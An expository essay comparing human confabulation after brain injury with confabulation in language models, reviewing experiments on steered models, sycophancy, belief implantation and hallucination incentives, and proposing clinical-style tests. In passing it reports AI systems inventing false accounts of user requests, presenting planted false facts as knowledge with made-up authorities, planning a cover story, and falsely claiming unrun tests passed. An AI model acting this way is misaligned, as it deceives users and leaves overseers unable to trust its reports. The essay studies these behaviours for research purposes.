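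However, anosognosia and confabulation do not always occur together. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) describes two patients with Alzheimer's disease. When A.R., a 77-year-old woman, saw pictures of foreign cities, she talked about journeys she had never made. When doctors questioned her, she gave plausible explanations for the discrepancies and for the lack of photographs. On a questionnaire about her difficulties, her own answers scored 8 and her carer's scored 20.

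A.G., a man in his late fifties, scored 5 on the same questionnaire against his carer's 7, and he complained about his memory himself. But he was certain that his sister was stealing from his house, and he told doctors that his wife gave him sleeping pills every night so she could see a lover. A.R. confabulated less often over the next year, though she remained unaware of her memory loss. A.G. continued to confabulate even though he knew about his.

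These are only two patients, and A.G.'s claims could be mistaken for delusions. Belli and colleagues call them confabulations partly because he seemed worried about his wife and sister rather than jealous or enraged. If they are right, a person can know that his memory is failing without knowing which memories to doubt. Similarly, a chatbot's general warning that it makes mistakes doesn't show which of its statements to doubt.

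### Models that misread a request

The closest experiment on models is by Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*. Without changing the text of the request, Ou altered the internal state of six open reasoning models so that they treated a request for a haiku on one topic as a request for a haiku on another. When Ou asked the models to repeat the request word for word, they named the wrong topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. In one case, a model asked for a haiku about a cellphone reasoned and wrote about quarks, and reported that the user had asked for quarks.

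Ou then added warnings to the request. One was only a note that something was off, another was an instruction to reread the request, and the most explicit named the true topic. Four of the models finished their poems reliably enough to score, which gave 96 poems for each kind of warning. The last column covers only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and shows how often that model explained the conflict in its reasoning trace by inventing something the user had done.

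| Warning | Poem on the wrong topic only | Poem on both topics | Poem on the right topic only | Traces with an invented story about the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% | not scored |
| Something is off | 80% | 10% | 4% | 8% |
| Reread the request | 77% | 13% | 4% | 33% |
| Names the true topic | 92% | 5% | 3% | 46% |

In the invented stories, the user had usually made a mistake or changed their mind. For example, when a user asked for a haiku about a quark, the altered model treated the topic as antibiotics. After a warning, it wrote in its trace that the user had first asked for a quark and then changed the topic to antibiotics, which the user had never mentioned. Like HW's adoption story, the invented correction reconciled two conflicting accounts.

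Ou sees the rise from 8% to 46% as a sign of confabulation, because the model invented more stories as the warnings confronted it more directly with the truth. But the figures come from only 72 traces, with about 2, 8 and 11 invented stories for the three warnings. The traces were also difficult to code, and Ou and the language model that coded them disagreed on 3 of 24.

The wording of the warnings may also explain part of the rise. The explicit warning stated what "the user asked for", so a model that had already registered a different topic could easily treat it as a correction from the user and reasonably infer that the user had changed their mind. But in 71% of the traces across the three warnings, the model kept asserting the wrong topic without saying that the user had changed their mind.

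Ou also tried correcting a model after it had answered. The altered model treated a plain request for a haiku as an instruction to write in French, to reply with a sonnet, or to write no haiku at all. When asked only whether it was sure that the user had requested this, the model kept its answer and defended the false request as genuine. A correction that named the true request restored the right output in all three cases, but in its trace the model still treated the false request as something the user had said and the correction as a later change of mind. Ou reports one representative run for each case.

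Ou's study has a single author and used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly to write short poems. A small trial on a model without reasoning training produced only a weak effect. Stronger models might notice the alteration, since Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected injected concepts in Lindsey's experiments. Ou suggests that Claude could detect them because it could compare the injected concept with a request it had read correctly. In Ou's experiment, the alteration changed how the model read the request itself, so it had no correct reading to compare against. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by running Ou's experiment on a frontier model.

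### Models that give in

Models often have the opposite weakness of giving way too easily. In Wu's experiments on choice blindness, the median model gave way in 91.4% of trials when a user praised the reply the model had rejected. But preferences have no right answer, so giving way was not necessarily a mistake.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used questions with a correct answer. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then told it another model's answer and that model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The other model did not exist, so the researchers could choose whether its answer agreed with Gemma's.

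When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer in 39% of trials if it could see its first answer and in 85% if the researchers had hidden it. Some of those changes were sensible, because an adviser who is always right deserves to be believed. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared Gemma with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule:

p′ = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

Here p is the reasoner's confidence in its first answer, a is the adviser's accuracy, and p′ is the confidence that should remain after the adviser disagrees. If p is 0.75 and a is 0.6, then p′ is about 0.67, so the reasoner should be less sure but keep its answer. It should switch only if a is higher than p.

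With its first answer hidden, Gemma raised its confidence by about as much as the rule prescribes when the adviser agreed, but lowered it about 2.6 times as much as prescribed when the adviser disagreed. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way question does no better than chance, so its advice should have no effect. Yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma switched its answer more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above roughly 0.77. Its confidence was fairly well calibrated, so many of the answers it gave up must have been correct.

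The same model, Gemma, could also become overconfident in its first answer when it saw that answer again with no new evidence. On an easy task, picking the even number out of two, Gemma corrected the answer in 74.5% of trials when the researchers had replaced it with the wrong one, but changed its own correct answer in only 8.8%, so it wasn't merely copying what it saw. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was also more likely to keep an answer it could see, and it gave too much weight to opposing advice.

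### Where the wrong information is

A comparison in Ou's study suggests that whether a model accepts a correction depends on where the wrong topic comes from. Ou left one model's state unaltered and wrote the wrong topic into the request as ordinary text, followed by the explicit warning, and the model wrote about the topic named in the warning in six of eight cases. When the wrong topic was in the altered state, the same kind of warning fully restored the right topic in only 3% of poems.

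Ou takes this as evidence that the altered model held a belief about its request and had not just misread it. The result seems equally compatible with a misreading that also affected how the model understood the warning. Either way, the wrong topic was much harder to correct when it was in the model's internal state during reading than when it was in the text.

But the unaltered model could accept the correction without detecting an error. It read one topic, then a statement that the user had asked for another, and it followed the later statement. It might well have followed a false correction just as readily. Because the model weighs information in the text against whatever comes next, errors there are easier to correct and correct answers are easier to overturn.

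McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, separated a model's text from its internal state more directly. The researchers pushed five models' activations towards an unrelated concept while the models answered questions, such as how to calculate a probability. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, sometimes stopped and restarted its answer. In one case it described a probability problem in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote, "Wait, I made a mistake!" Its second attempt was much better, though it mentioned a law of optics.

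Llama started again in 7.4% of its disturbed answers, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. The four smaller models restarted successfully in less than 1% of theirs. None of the models started again in 7,892 undisturbed answers. A model in an altered state can therefore sometimes correct itself. In this experiment, unlike in Ou's, the model probably still processed the question correctly, so it could compare its off-topic words with the question.

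McKenzie and colleagues then gave the openings of these off-topic answers to an unaltered copy of Llama, as if it had written them. The copy started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. In the matching comparison, the altered model started again in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of its restarts improved the answer. Both versions had the same words to reread, so the difference came from the state of the model reading them. Still, the unaltered copy did not start again after most of the off-topic openings, which shows that a model can fail to correct an error even when the error is in the text it is reading.

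False information can also be in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) gave false facts to versions of the small model Qwen3-8B. One example was that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas. An ordinary version only read the fact in its prompt. Another had learned from many examples to treat facts in a marked part of the prompt as true. Each of the remaining versions had been trained on thousands of documents that assumed a single false fact.

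The researchers asked each version about the fact, told it that reliable sources disagreed, and finally told it to correct itself because authoritative references said the opposite. The versions with the fact in their weights held to it most often, and the ordinary version least often. When the ordinary model went along with a false fact, it almost always said it came from the prompt. The version trained to accept such facts sometimes presented them as its own knowledge, invented authorities to support them and dismissed the truth as outdated.

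HW's position was closer to that of the altered models. His interviewer could tell him what was in the record, but HW had to judge it with the same damaged memory that had produced the figure of four months. A brain injury and a deliberate change to a network's activations have little in common beyond where the fault lies.

Whether a model holds to a false account after correction depends on where the error is, but also on the model's confidence, as Kumaran and colleagues found, and on pressure from the user, as in Wu's experiments.

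### Agreement without insight

A patient or a model may accept a correction without understanding it. Patients with anosodiaphoria acknowledge their impairment in words but show little concern and act as if they did not have it. Moscovitch's deferential patients may agree with the examiner without remembering anything differently.

Ou's models show a similar gap between words and actions. In 90 warned runs, a model mentioned the true topic when Ou asked it to repeat the request, but in 83 of them the poem still was not about that topic. The specific correction did restore the output, but it left the false history in the trace, so a user who saw only the new poem would have thought the misunderstanding was over.

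A model can also learn to say it is correcting itself without getting better at it. McKenzie and colleagues trained the small Llama 3.1 8B on examples in which a model says it has gone wrong and starts again. The trained model restarted more often under disturbance, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. Telling the larger Llama to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic had a similar effect. It restarted in 31.7% of answers, up from 7.4%, but still only about half of the restarts succeeded.

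This makes "Are you sure?" a poor way to confront a model. The question adds pressure but no evidence, so the model may abandon a correct answer and keep a false account of the request. It is better to name the specific error and point to a record the model can read, though the model may then change only its answer. If the fault could be in the model's state, someone else has to compare the record with the answer, and an unaltered copy of the model may do that better than the original. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* also reports great resistance to confrontation among patients, but the treatment it tested relied on systematic feedback over many sessions.

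A correction in a chat normally lasts only as long as the text stays in the context. Unless the developer saves the correction or trains the model on it, the next conversation starts with the same weights and can produce the same error, much as Lenzoni and colleagues' patients may return to an older picture of themselves. Asking the question again in a new conversation shows whether the correction lasted. Within one conversation, the questioner can offer a false correction as well as the true one. If the model accepts both equally readily, its agreement is not evidence that it has recognised its mistake.

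## Filling a gap instead of admitting ignorance

When asked how long he had been married, HW gave an answer instead of saying he didn't know. The oldest explanation is that such patients are covering a gap in their memory. According to Schnider (2003), early observers saw some patients invent answers as if to avoid embarrassment about what they had forgotten. Psychiatrists called these answers "confabulations out of embarrassment". As late as 1994, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual described confabulation as reciting imaginary events to fill gaps in memory.

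According to this explanation, an invented answer takes the place of a missing memory, and the patient gives it to save face. *Stranger than Fiction* makes only the first of these claims about HW. The second can be true only if the patient senses the gap. If he senses it consciously and hides it, he is deceiving the examiner rather than confabulating, so the face-saving has to be unconscious.

A patient known as MG shows why the gap-filling idea appeals to clinicians. While he waited for a brain scan, he told the radiologist that he had come to hospital that day with a friend who was being admitted, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and had sent him for the scan. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* reports that there was no friend, but that the radiologist suspected nothing. The story explained why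 MG was in a hospital by making him a visitor who happened to need a scan.

### Questions nobody can answer

If patients fill gaps in general, they should also answer questions that nobody knows the answer to. In *A longitudinal study of confabulation*, Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues (2016) asked 13 confabulating patients 165 questions, then repeated them about a year later. Healthy people cannot answer thirty of the questions, such as what they did on 13 March 1985 or what Marilyn Monroe's father did for a living, so the correct reply to these was "I don't know".

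The patients confabulated on about 22% of all questions in the first session and 18% in the second. Each of them confabulated on at least 40% of the questions about events in their own lives. Yet the unanswerable questions were among those they answered best, along with simple personal facts such as their date of birth. Healthy people did better on every type of question, and the patients confabulated more on the unanswerable questions than when defining words.

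In 1996, Schnider and colleagues tested the same idea by asking about 15 real items, such as Prince Charles and Los Angeles, mixed with 15 invented ones, such as Princess Lolita, a place called Premont and a "water-cove". Anyone who explained an invented item, instead of saying they didn't know it, was filling a gap.

| Group | People tested | Invented items answered, mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
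| Patients who acted on confabulations | 5 | 3.2 | 1 | 0–8 |
| Other amnesic patients | 10 | 1.1 | 0 | 0–6 |
| Healthy people | 12 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0–3 |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and nine of the 15 patients answered none of the invented questions. But the first group answered four times as many on average as the healthy people, and with only five patients in that group, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Two of those five gave nearly all of the group's answers. The experiment therefore shows that patients can confabulate without filling gaps indiscriminately, but some may do both.

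Some patients also didn't have the memory gap that their confabulations were supposed to fill. In another part of the study, patients watched a long series of pictures and had to say which ones had appeared before. Several confabulating patients scored in the normal range, so they could store new information. Patients who added more false words when recalling a list also tended to remember more of the real ones. Schnider and colleagues suggest that these false words are a side effect of searching widely through a poor memory, which doesn't require any wish to hide memory failures.

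Nahum and colleagues asked 25 amnesic patients the invented questions, and only five answered any of them. Patients who acted on their confabulations did not answer significantly more than the others. However, among the 15 patients who took both tests, the number of invented questions a patient answered correlated with how often he or she confabulated in an interview (0.69, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This is the best evidence for gap-filling in patients, but it depends heavily on the man with the spy missions, who scored highest on both measures. Without him, the correlation falls to about 0.30, which is too weak to mean much in so small a group.

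None of these results completely rules out embarrassment. Forgetting what one did on a particular day in 1985 isn't embarrassing, so a patient trying to save face could safely admit it. The invented names are a better test of embarrassment, since a patient might think he ought to know who Princess Lolita is.

Some patients, however, do confabulate answers to unanswerable questions. Kopelman reports that his patient C had a raised confabulation score on unanswerable questions about his own past, and said Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur. Jarrett (2008), in *Are brain damaged people who confabulate even trying to remember?*, describes M.L., a 55-year-old woman who confabulated after an aneurysm. When researchers asked her what job Baudelaire's sister had done, she said "tailor", whereas healthy people said they didn't know. She confabulated just as much on easy questions as on impossible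 ones.

M.L. is a poor example of gap-filling, though. She also invented new features when she copied a simple line drawing, and she gave the origins of words when asked to define them. The drawing was in front of her, so she had no gap in memory to fill. The researchers who studied her concluded that she was failing to choose the right mental process for each task, and often wasn't trying to remember.

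The contrast between yesterday and 1985 suggests a simpler explanation for most patients, which is that they can recognise and admit a gap in memory but don't notice one when they confabulate. On this view, as in Dalla Barba's theory, a question about yesterday brings up an old routine that the patient mistakes for a memory. A question about a random date decades ago brings nothing to mind, and the patient says so.

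### Flattering stories

According to a related theory, patients confabulate because the false version is more pleasant or protects their sense of who they are. The psychologists Martin Conway and Pamela Tacchi proposed in 1996 that confabulation helps patients keep a coherent picture of themselves. Aikaterini Fotopoulou and her colleagues later found that confabulations were biased towards the positive, and suggested that patients' wishes influence what they recall. Another group found a similar bias in what confabulating patients falsely recalled and recognised.

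Some confabulations are unflattering. One patient studied by Nahum and colleagues believed that his wife and daughter had died, and the man with the spy missions believed that soldiers had come to kill him. C said he had not seen his brother for a long time because the brother had emigrated, but the brother visited every week.

Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, object that patients who act on their confabulations mostly carry out ordinary habits, such as going to business meetings. They also tested whether pleasant material interferes with Schnider's reality filter. Nineteen healthy volunteers saw the same pleasant and neutral photographs in two runs and had to report only pictures repeated within the current run. In the second run, they correctly rejected 96.2% of the pleasant pictures and 96.7% of the neutral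 ones when each first appeared. The electrical signal that marks the filter was equally strong for both.

This is weak evidence against the motivational theory, because a pleasant photograph has nothing to do with the person looking at it, whereas a patient who wants to be back at work has a motive to believe that he is. On the other hand, almost any routine from before an injury is more pleasant than a hospital ward, so confabulations drawn from old habits will look flattering even if no wish is involved. To tell whether wishes or habits are responsible, researchers would have to compare a patient's confabulations with his true memories from the same period of his life.

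In Schnider's reasonable compromise, gap-filling and wishes may explain some false answers to questions, and may influence what a false idea is about and how readily the patient talks about it. They don't explain why a patient packs a suitcase and leaves for a meeting that nobody has arranged.

### Guessing under right-or-wrong marking

Language models may fill gaps because their developers reward them for it, rather than to avoid embarrassment. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, starting with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Many facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model that has hardly seen such a fact can't work it out. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that the model's error rate on these facts should be at least roughly the share of them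 that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear just once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Developers who want high scores then favour models that guess. If p is the chance that a guess is right and k is the number of points lost for a wrong answer, the expected score for guessing is:

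E = p − k(1 − p)

Abstaining always scores 0. If wrong answers aren't penalized, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so guessing is better. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, and the model should abstain.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
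| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Even a small penalty for errors can make abstaining better than guessing. For the 10% guess, a penalty of more than a ninth of a point is enough. Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. With a threshold of 75%, each error loses three points, so answering raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

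OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores higher if only right answers count. If each wrong answer also subtracts a point, the newer model scores higher, with −4 per 100 questions compared with −51 for the older one.

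That comparison doesn't show that marking caused the difference, since the two models differed in many ways. Experiments that change the reward during training are more informative. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Song, Shi and Zhao found that ordinary training on mathematics problems made models much less willing to decline unanswerable ones. Making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable largely restored this willingness. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei and colleagues found that models gave fewer false answers when trained with a scheme that scored abstentions above errors than when trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

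These results support the argument as it applies to questions with known answers. Explanations of hidden causes are harder to mark, because the person or program judging them may not know the cause either. Such a judge can only reward explanations that sound right, so p becomes the chance that the explanation convinces the judge, which may be high even when the explanation is very unlikely to be true. A penalty for errors won't help if nobody can identify the errors, so developers would need to plant the causes themselves to apply it.

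The popular picture of confabulation as gap-filling fits models better than patients. Most confabulating patients say "I don't know" when nothing comes to mind, and no one has trained them to guess instead. A model can produce a plausible answer to almost any question, and ordinary grading doesn't reward it for abstaining. This grading explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why Qwen3-235B guessed "apple" so often after researchers injected other concepts.

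### Faults in systems outside the model

An engineer who asks a model why a server failed may be asking about a cause that the available logs don't show. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, defines an "observability gap" for such cases:

Gap = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the true causes before anyone looks at the evidence, and I(O; C) is how much of it the observable signals remove. Suppose a server failure has four equally likely causes, which is two bits of uncertainty. If the logs rule out two of them, they remove one of the two bits, so the gap is 0.5. If the logs would look the same whatever the cause, the gap is 1, and the best guess is right a quarter of the time. When a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, guessing still raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, the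 guess has an expected score of −0.5.

Chacón Sartori tested models on two engineering tasks. In compiler optimisation, the models had to improve how software translates a program for a computer, but could observe little of what determined the result. They often chose changes that worked but gave the wrong reason, and by his measure their success at acting was 31 percentage points higher than their success at explaining. In the other task, tuning the settings that control how a network learns, they could observe much more. Their explanations were often right but their changes often failed, leaving a gap of similar size in the opposite direction. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have used coherence to tell the good ones from the bad.

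The study suggests that a successful repair is poor evidence for the diagnosis that came with it. A model might recommend restarting a server because of a memory leak, but the restart might work because it cleared a stuck connection. Chacón Sartori borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are simple and satisfying, and ones likely to be true. Models learn from text that people find convincing, so they may be better at producing lovely explanations than likely ones.

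But the size of the effect is very uncertain. The total swing between the two tasks was 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 33 to 91. The tasks also differed in more than what the models could observe, and Chacón Sartori does not claim that observability caused the reversal. He also counts an explanation as correct only if the stated cause matches changes in the observable measurements, so when there is little to observe, even a true explanation may have nothing to match.

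Grading diagnoses only as right or wrong also leaves out the most important answer here, that the evidence doesn't identify the cause. To measure how often models give this answer, researchers could plant a fault and remove the one log that reveals it. They could then count how often a model names a cause the remaining logs don't support, and how often it reports that it can't tell. Repeating the test with the log restored would identify a model that always abstains. A model with tools could do better still by requesting the missing log. Replit's agent might similarly have avoided its false answer about the rollback by checking the documentation or attempting the rollback before it replied.

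### Indifference, flattery and concealment

Some writers would call these false explanations "bullshit" rather than confabulation. In *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater borrow the term from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for talk produced without regard for whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. The term avoids the clinical comparison, and it suits a system that first learned to produce likely text.

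Changing the evidence would help distinguish indifference from confabulation. Suppose a model blames the database when a log is missing, but names the true cause once an engineer supplies the log. Its answer depended on the evidence and was wrong when evidence was missing, as P.S.'s was when he used the chicken he could see to explain the shovel. A model that kept blaming the database with the same confidence would look more like a case of indifference, although it might have failed to read the log. M.L., who answered easy and impossible questions alike, seems closer to indifference than most patients.

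A model may also name a cause to please the user. To test this, researchers could run the same conversation twice, changing only whether the user suspects the network or a recent update. If the diagnosis changes to match the suspicion, the model is deferring to the user. The user would have to call the suspicion just a hunch, because an engineer's opinion is normally evidence that a sensible model should give some weight. If the model names the same unsupported cause in both versions, and in a third where the user suspects nothing, it isn't doing so to agree with the user.

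A model can conceal the cause of an anomaly only if it knows the cause. DeepSeek-R1 could read the planted reason for leaving out Einstein, and its reasoning trace contained a plan for a cover story. A model that can't see the cause can still conceal its ignorance. It would be good evidence of this if the model noted in its trace that a log was missing, then stated the cause as fact in its reply. A trace with no mention of the log proves little, since models often leave things that influenced them out of their traces.

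The argument by Kalai and colleagues makes this last possibility hard to dismiss. A model that guesses because guessing is rewarded may have usable information about how unsure it is. Researchers could ask it to bet on its explanation, or tell it that it will lose points for a wrong answer. If it then assigns the explanation a 10% probability or withdraws it, the original flat statement was closer to a bluff than to anything HW said. If it repeatedly bets everything on wrong causes across many planted faults, it behaves much more like a confabulating patient.

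## Clinical tests that could be adapted for models

Asking a model to bet on its explanation is useful only if someone knows the true cause. Clinicians have the same problem with patients, so they check the facts with relatives, include questions nobody can answer, or control what the patient has seen. Each method could work on a model but would need changes.

### Dalla Barba's interview

Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery is a structured interview with 165 questions, 15 in each of 11 categories. The trial in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* used a Spanish version with 60 questions in seven categories. The table gives an example from each category and a question that could serve the same purpose for a model.

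| Category | Question for a patient | Possible question for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in one's life | What did you eat for dinner last night? | Which command did you run just before the error? |
| Personal facts | What is your address? | Which tools can you use in this session? |
| General knowledge | What happened to the Twin Towers? | The same question |
| Word meanings | What does "bed" mean? | The same question |
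| Unanswerable, about one's life | What did you do on 13 March 1985? | What did another user ask you this morning? |
| Unanswerable, general | Who won the World Cup in 1977? | Why did a server crash in a year for which nobody kept logs? |
| Invented words | What does "adikapo" mean? | What does this newly invented error code mean? |

The examiner marks each answer as correct, wrong, confabulated or "I don't know", using facts about the patient's life supplied by relatives. Dalla Barba and colleagues count a minor distortion as wrong and a major discrepancy as confabulated, and they concede that the boundary is arbitrary. They set numerical limits only for questions about time. For example, a wrong year counts as confabulated only if it is off by more than five years. Nobody can check an answer about the future, so the raters looked for contradictions with the patient's situation, as when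 a man who was in hospital and used a wheelchair said he was going to work the next day. Despite the loose criterion, four raters agreed on every answer.

For a model, logs and other records would have to take the place of relatives. The size of a mistake would also be a poor guide to whether the model confabulated, so raters should judge whether the evidence available to the model supported its answer. Naming the wrong disk after misreading a log is an ordinary error, even if the consequences are serious. If the model named a disk without having seen any log, it made up its answer, even if the answer is nearly right.

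Some of the unanswerable questions would need replacing. The model did not exist in 1985, so "I don't know" isn't the best reply to a question about what it did then. It may also have learned from film biographies in its training data what Marilyn Monroe's father did for a living. There was no men's football World Cup in 1977, so a model that points this out deserves a mark, although the expected answer is "I don't know".

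One item in another interview, the Provoked Confabulation Test, comes closer to asking about a hidden cause. As Rensen et al. (2021) describe it, the examiner shows the patient only a picture of a doctor and asks which ward the doctor works on. An experimenter could similarly show a model only an error message and ask which of several servers produced it.

Clinicians can also repeat the interview. When Dalla Barba and colleagues did so after about a year, patients confabulated again on the same question 45% of the time, and in 73% of those cases the content was consistent with the first answer. *The confabulation battery* (Dalla Barba, 2018) includes results from healthy French and Italian volunteers to show what is normal. A model has no obvious normal group, so the fairest comparison is probably with engineers who see the same logs.

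### Schnider's two runs of pictures

Schnider's recognition task tests whether a person can tell what belongs to the present from what is merely familiar. In the 1996 version by Schnider and colleagues, patients saw 120 drawings for two seconds each. Eight appeared six times and the rest once. For each drawing, the patients had to say whether they had already seen it in that run.

An hour later, they did a second run with the same drawings, but eight that had appeared only once now kept coming back. By this time every drawing looked familiar, so a patient who relied on familiarity would wrongly say "yes" when a drawing first appeared. The researchers measured the confusion as the rise in false positives (FP) relative to correct recognitions, or hits (H), between the two runs:

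C = FP₂/H₂ − FP₁/H₁

Suppose a patient has 32 hits and 4 false positives in the first run, then 30 hits and 15 false positives in the second. His score is 15/30 − 4/32, or about 0.38. Dividing by hits adjusts for patients who recognise few drawings or who tend to say "yes" when unsure.

Five patients who acted on their confabulations took the test, and each scored higher than every other amnesic patient and every healthy volunteer. Schnider reports that healthy people find the task easy, and that it was very hard to design a version that lowered their performance.

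Giving a model the same task would reveal little. If both runs were in its context, it could look back and check which drawings had appeared since the second run began. If the first run was in a separate conversation, the old drawings would not be familiar, so the model would have nothing to suppress.

A better version would use old information that resembles the present problem. Researchers could show a model the log of a past server failure caused by a full disk, followed by the log of a new failure with similar symptoms and a different cause. They would measure how often the model blamed a full disk with and without the old log, then subtract one rate from the other, as Schnider and colleagues did. An old fault can be evidence about a new one, so the context should also state that engineers had replaced the disk and that the new one was nearly empty. A model that still blamed the disk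 would be using information that no longer applied. This would resemble the patients' error, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was similar.

### Tests of source memory

In a common test of source memory, people learn two lists of words some time apart. They then pick out the learned words from a set that also contains new ones, and say which list each came from. The examiner scores the choice of list only for words the person has recognised, so that forgetting a word doesn't count as misjudging its source. One of Schnider's patients could recognise words she had learned one and two hours earlier, but when she saw a word from each list together, she could not tell which she had learned first.

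Schnider and colleagues avoided this kind of test for most of their patients because it requires explicit recollection, which amnesia impairs. This is less of a problem with a model, since experimenters can keep both lists in its context. Ranjan and colleagues' word-pair task is already a version of this test for models.

After a model names a cause, researchers could ask it to quote the line that supports its explanation and say whether that line came from the log, the user or its own earlier reply. A simple program could then check whether the line exists and where it came from. The model has invented evidence if the quotation appears nowhere in the context, and has made a source error if it attributes its own earlier guess to the log. The model should also be free to answer that it relied on general knowledge.

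A correct quotation would show that the model's explanation had some support, which is useful to an engineer. It would not show that the quoted line led the model to its answer, because the model might have guessed the cause first and looked for a supporting line only when asked for one.

### Ratings by people who know the truth

Interviews capture only the confabulations that questions draw out. The Nijmegen–Venray Confabulation List also covers spontaneous ones, because nursing staff who know the patient fill it in from what they have seen. This takes five to ten minutes. On the original list, staff rate 20 items on a five-point scale, including whether the patient talks about visitors who never came, whether anyone can correct his stories, and whether he acts on them, for example by walking to the door to wait for somebody.

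Rensen et al. analysed the ratings of 252 patients with Korsakoff syndrome and found that the items fell into four groups: provoked confabulations, spontaneous confabulations, the severity of the spontaneous ones, and a distorted sense of reality. No single factor accounted for all the items, so they dropped the total score. A single confabulation score would be equally doubtful for models, because a model might readily invent causes when asked but rarely act on them.

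Rensen et al. also dropped an item on whether the patient admits to not remembering something. In their data, patients with a more distorted sense of reality tended to admit it more often, which they considered implausible. But many confabulating patients say "I don't know" when nothing comes to mind, so the finding may have been real. A list for models would need this item, because it measures abstention.

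*Identification and Evaluation of Neuropsychological Tools*, a review of tests for alcohol-related impairment, reports that the list separated Korsakoff patients from other heavy drinkers better than Dalla Barba's battery. However, the raters knew the diagnoses and may have expected the Korsakoff patients to confabulate.

For a model, the informants could be engineers who supervise an agent. They would rate a week of its ordinary work, looking for unprompted false claims, such as a report that a test had passed when nobody had run it. They would also note whether the agent acted on such a claim, for example by releasing the untested software. They should not know which model they are rating. Unlike nurses, who have to rely on what they noticed and remember, the engineers could read the agent's full logs, which can contain every command it ran.

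### Attempts so far

*The Character of Confabulation* (ICML 2026) turns Kopelman's provoked and spontaneous types into three measurements: how confidently the model delivers an answer, estimated from the entropy of its next-token predictions; how much narrative it builds around the answer; and how far its stated confidence differs from its actual confidence. The researchers applied these measures to 200 answers that a small version of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave to trivia questions.

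| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17% | 3% |
| Refused to answer | 0% | 69% |
| Confabulated | 66% (29% spontaneous, 37% provoked) | not reported |

The measurements sorted the answers into six categories. On 50 examples, the result agreed with labels assigned by hand at κ = 0.71. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (a − c)/(1 − c)

Here a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. If c were 0.3, for example, a κ of 0.71 would mean that the two sets of labels matched about 80% of the time.

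If each wrong answer loses a point, the model scores −66 per 100 questions with reasoning and −25 without it, even though its accuracy is clearly higher with reasoning. This supports the researchers' main argument, that measuring only accuracy hides a change in how the model fails.

Their use of "spontaneous" is harder to defend. Every answer followed a trivia question, so none was spontaneous in the ordinary clinical sense. The researchers used the word for confident, elaborate and coherent answers. Schnider and colleagues had already rejected similar criteria as arbitrary, because patients can act on plain stories too. One of their patients, who had no grandiose ideas, went to a doctor's office and asked to use the telephone to arrange that afternoon's deer hunt.

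Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar, in *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, relied on human judgement instead. Three cognitive science students labelled 608 replies from Llama 3.1 8B and found confabulations in 59% of them. The prompts were designed to elicit confabulations, some by including a false assumption, so this figure does not estimate how often the model confabulates in normal use.

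The students' agreement was 0.605 for a single rater and 0.821 for the average of all three, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging three raters accounts for the higher figure, so it doesn't mean that any two students agreed closely. If researchers planted the cause of a model's anomaly, raters would at least not have to judge what the true cause was.

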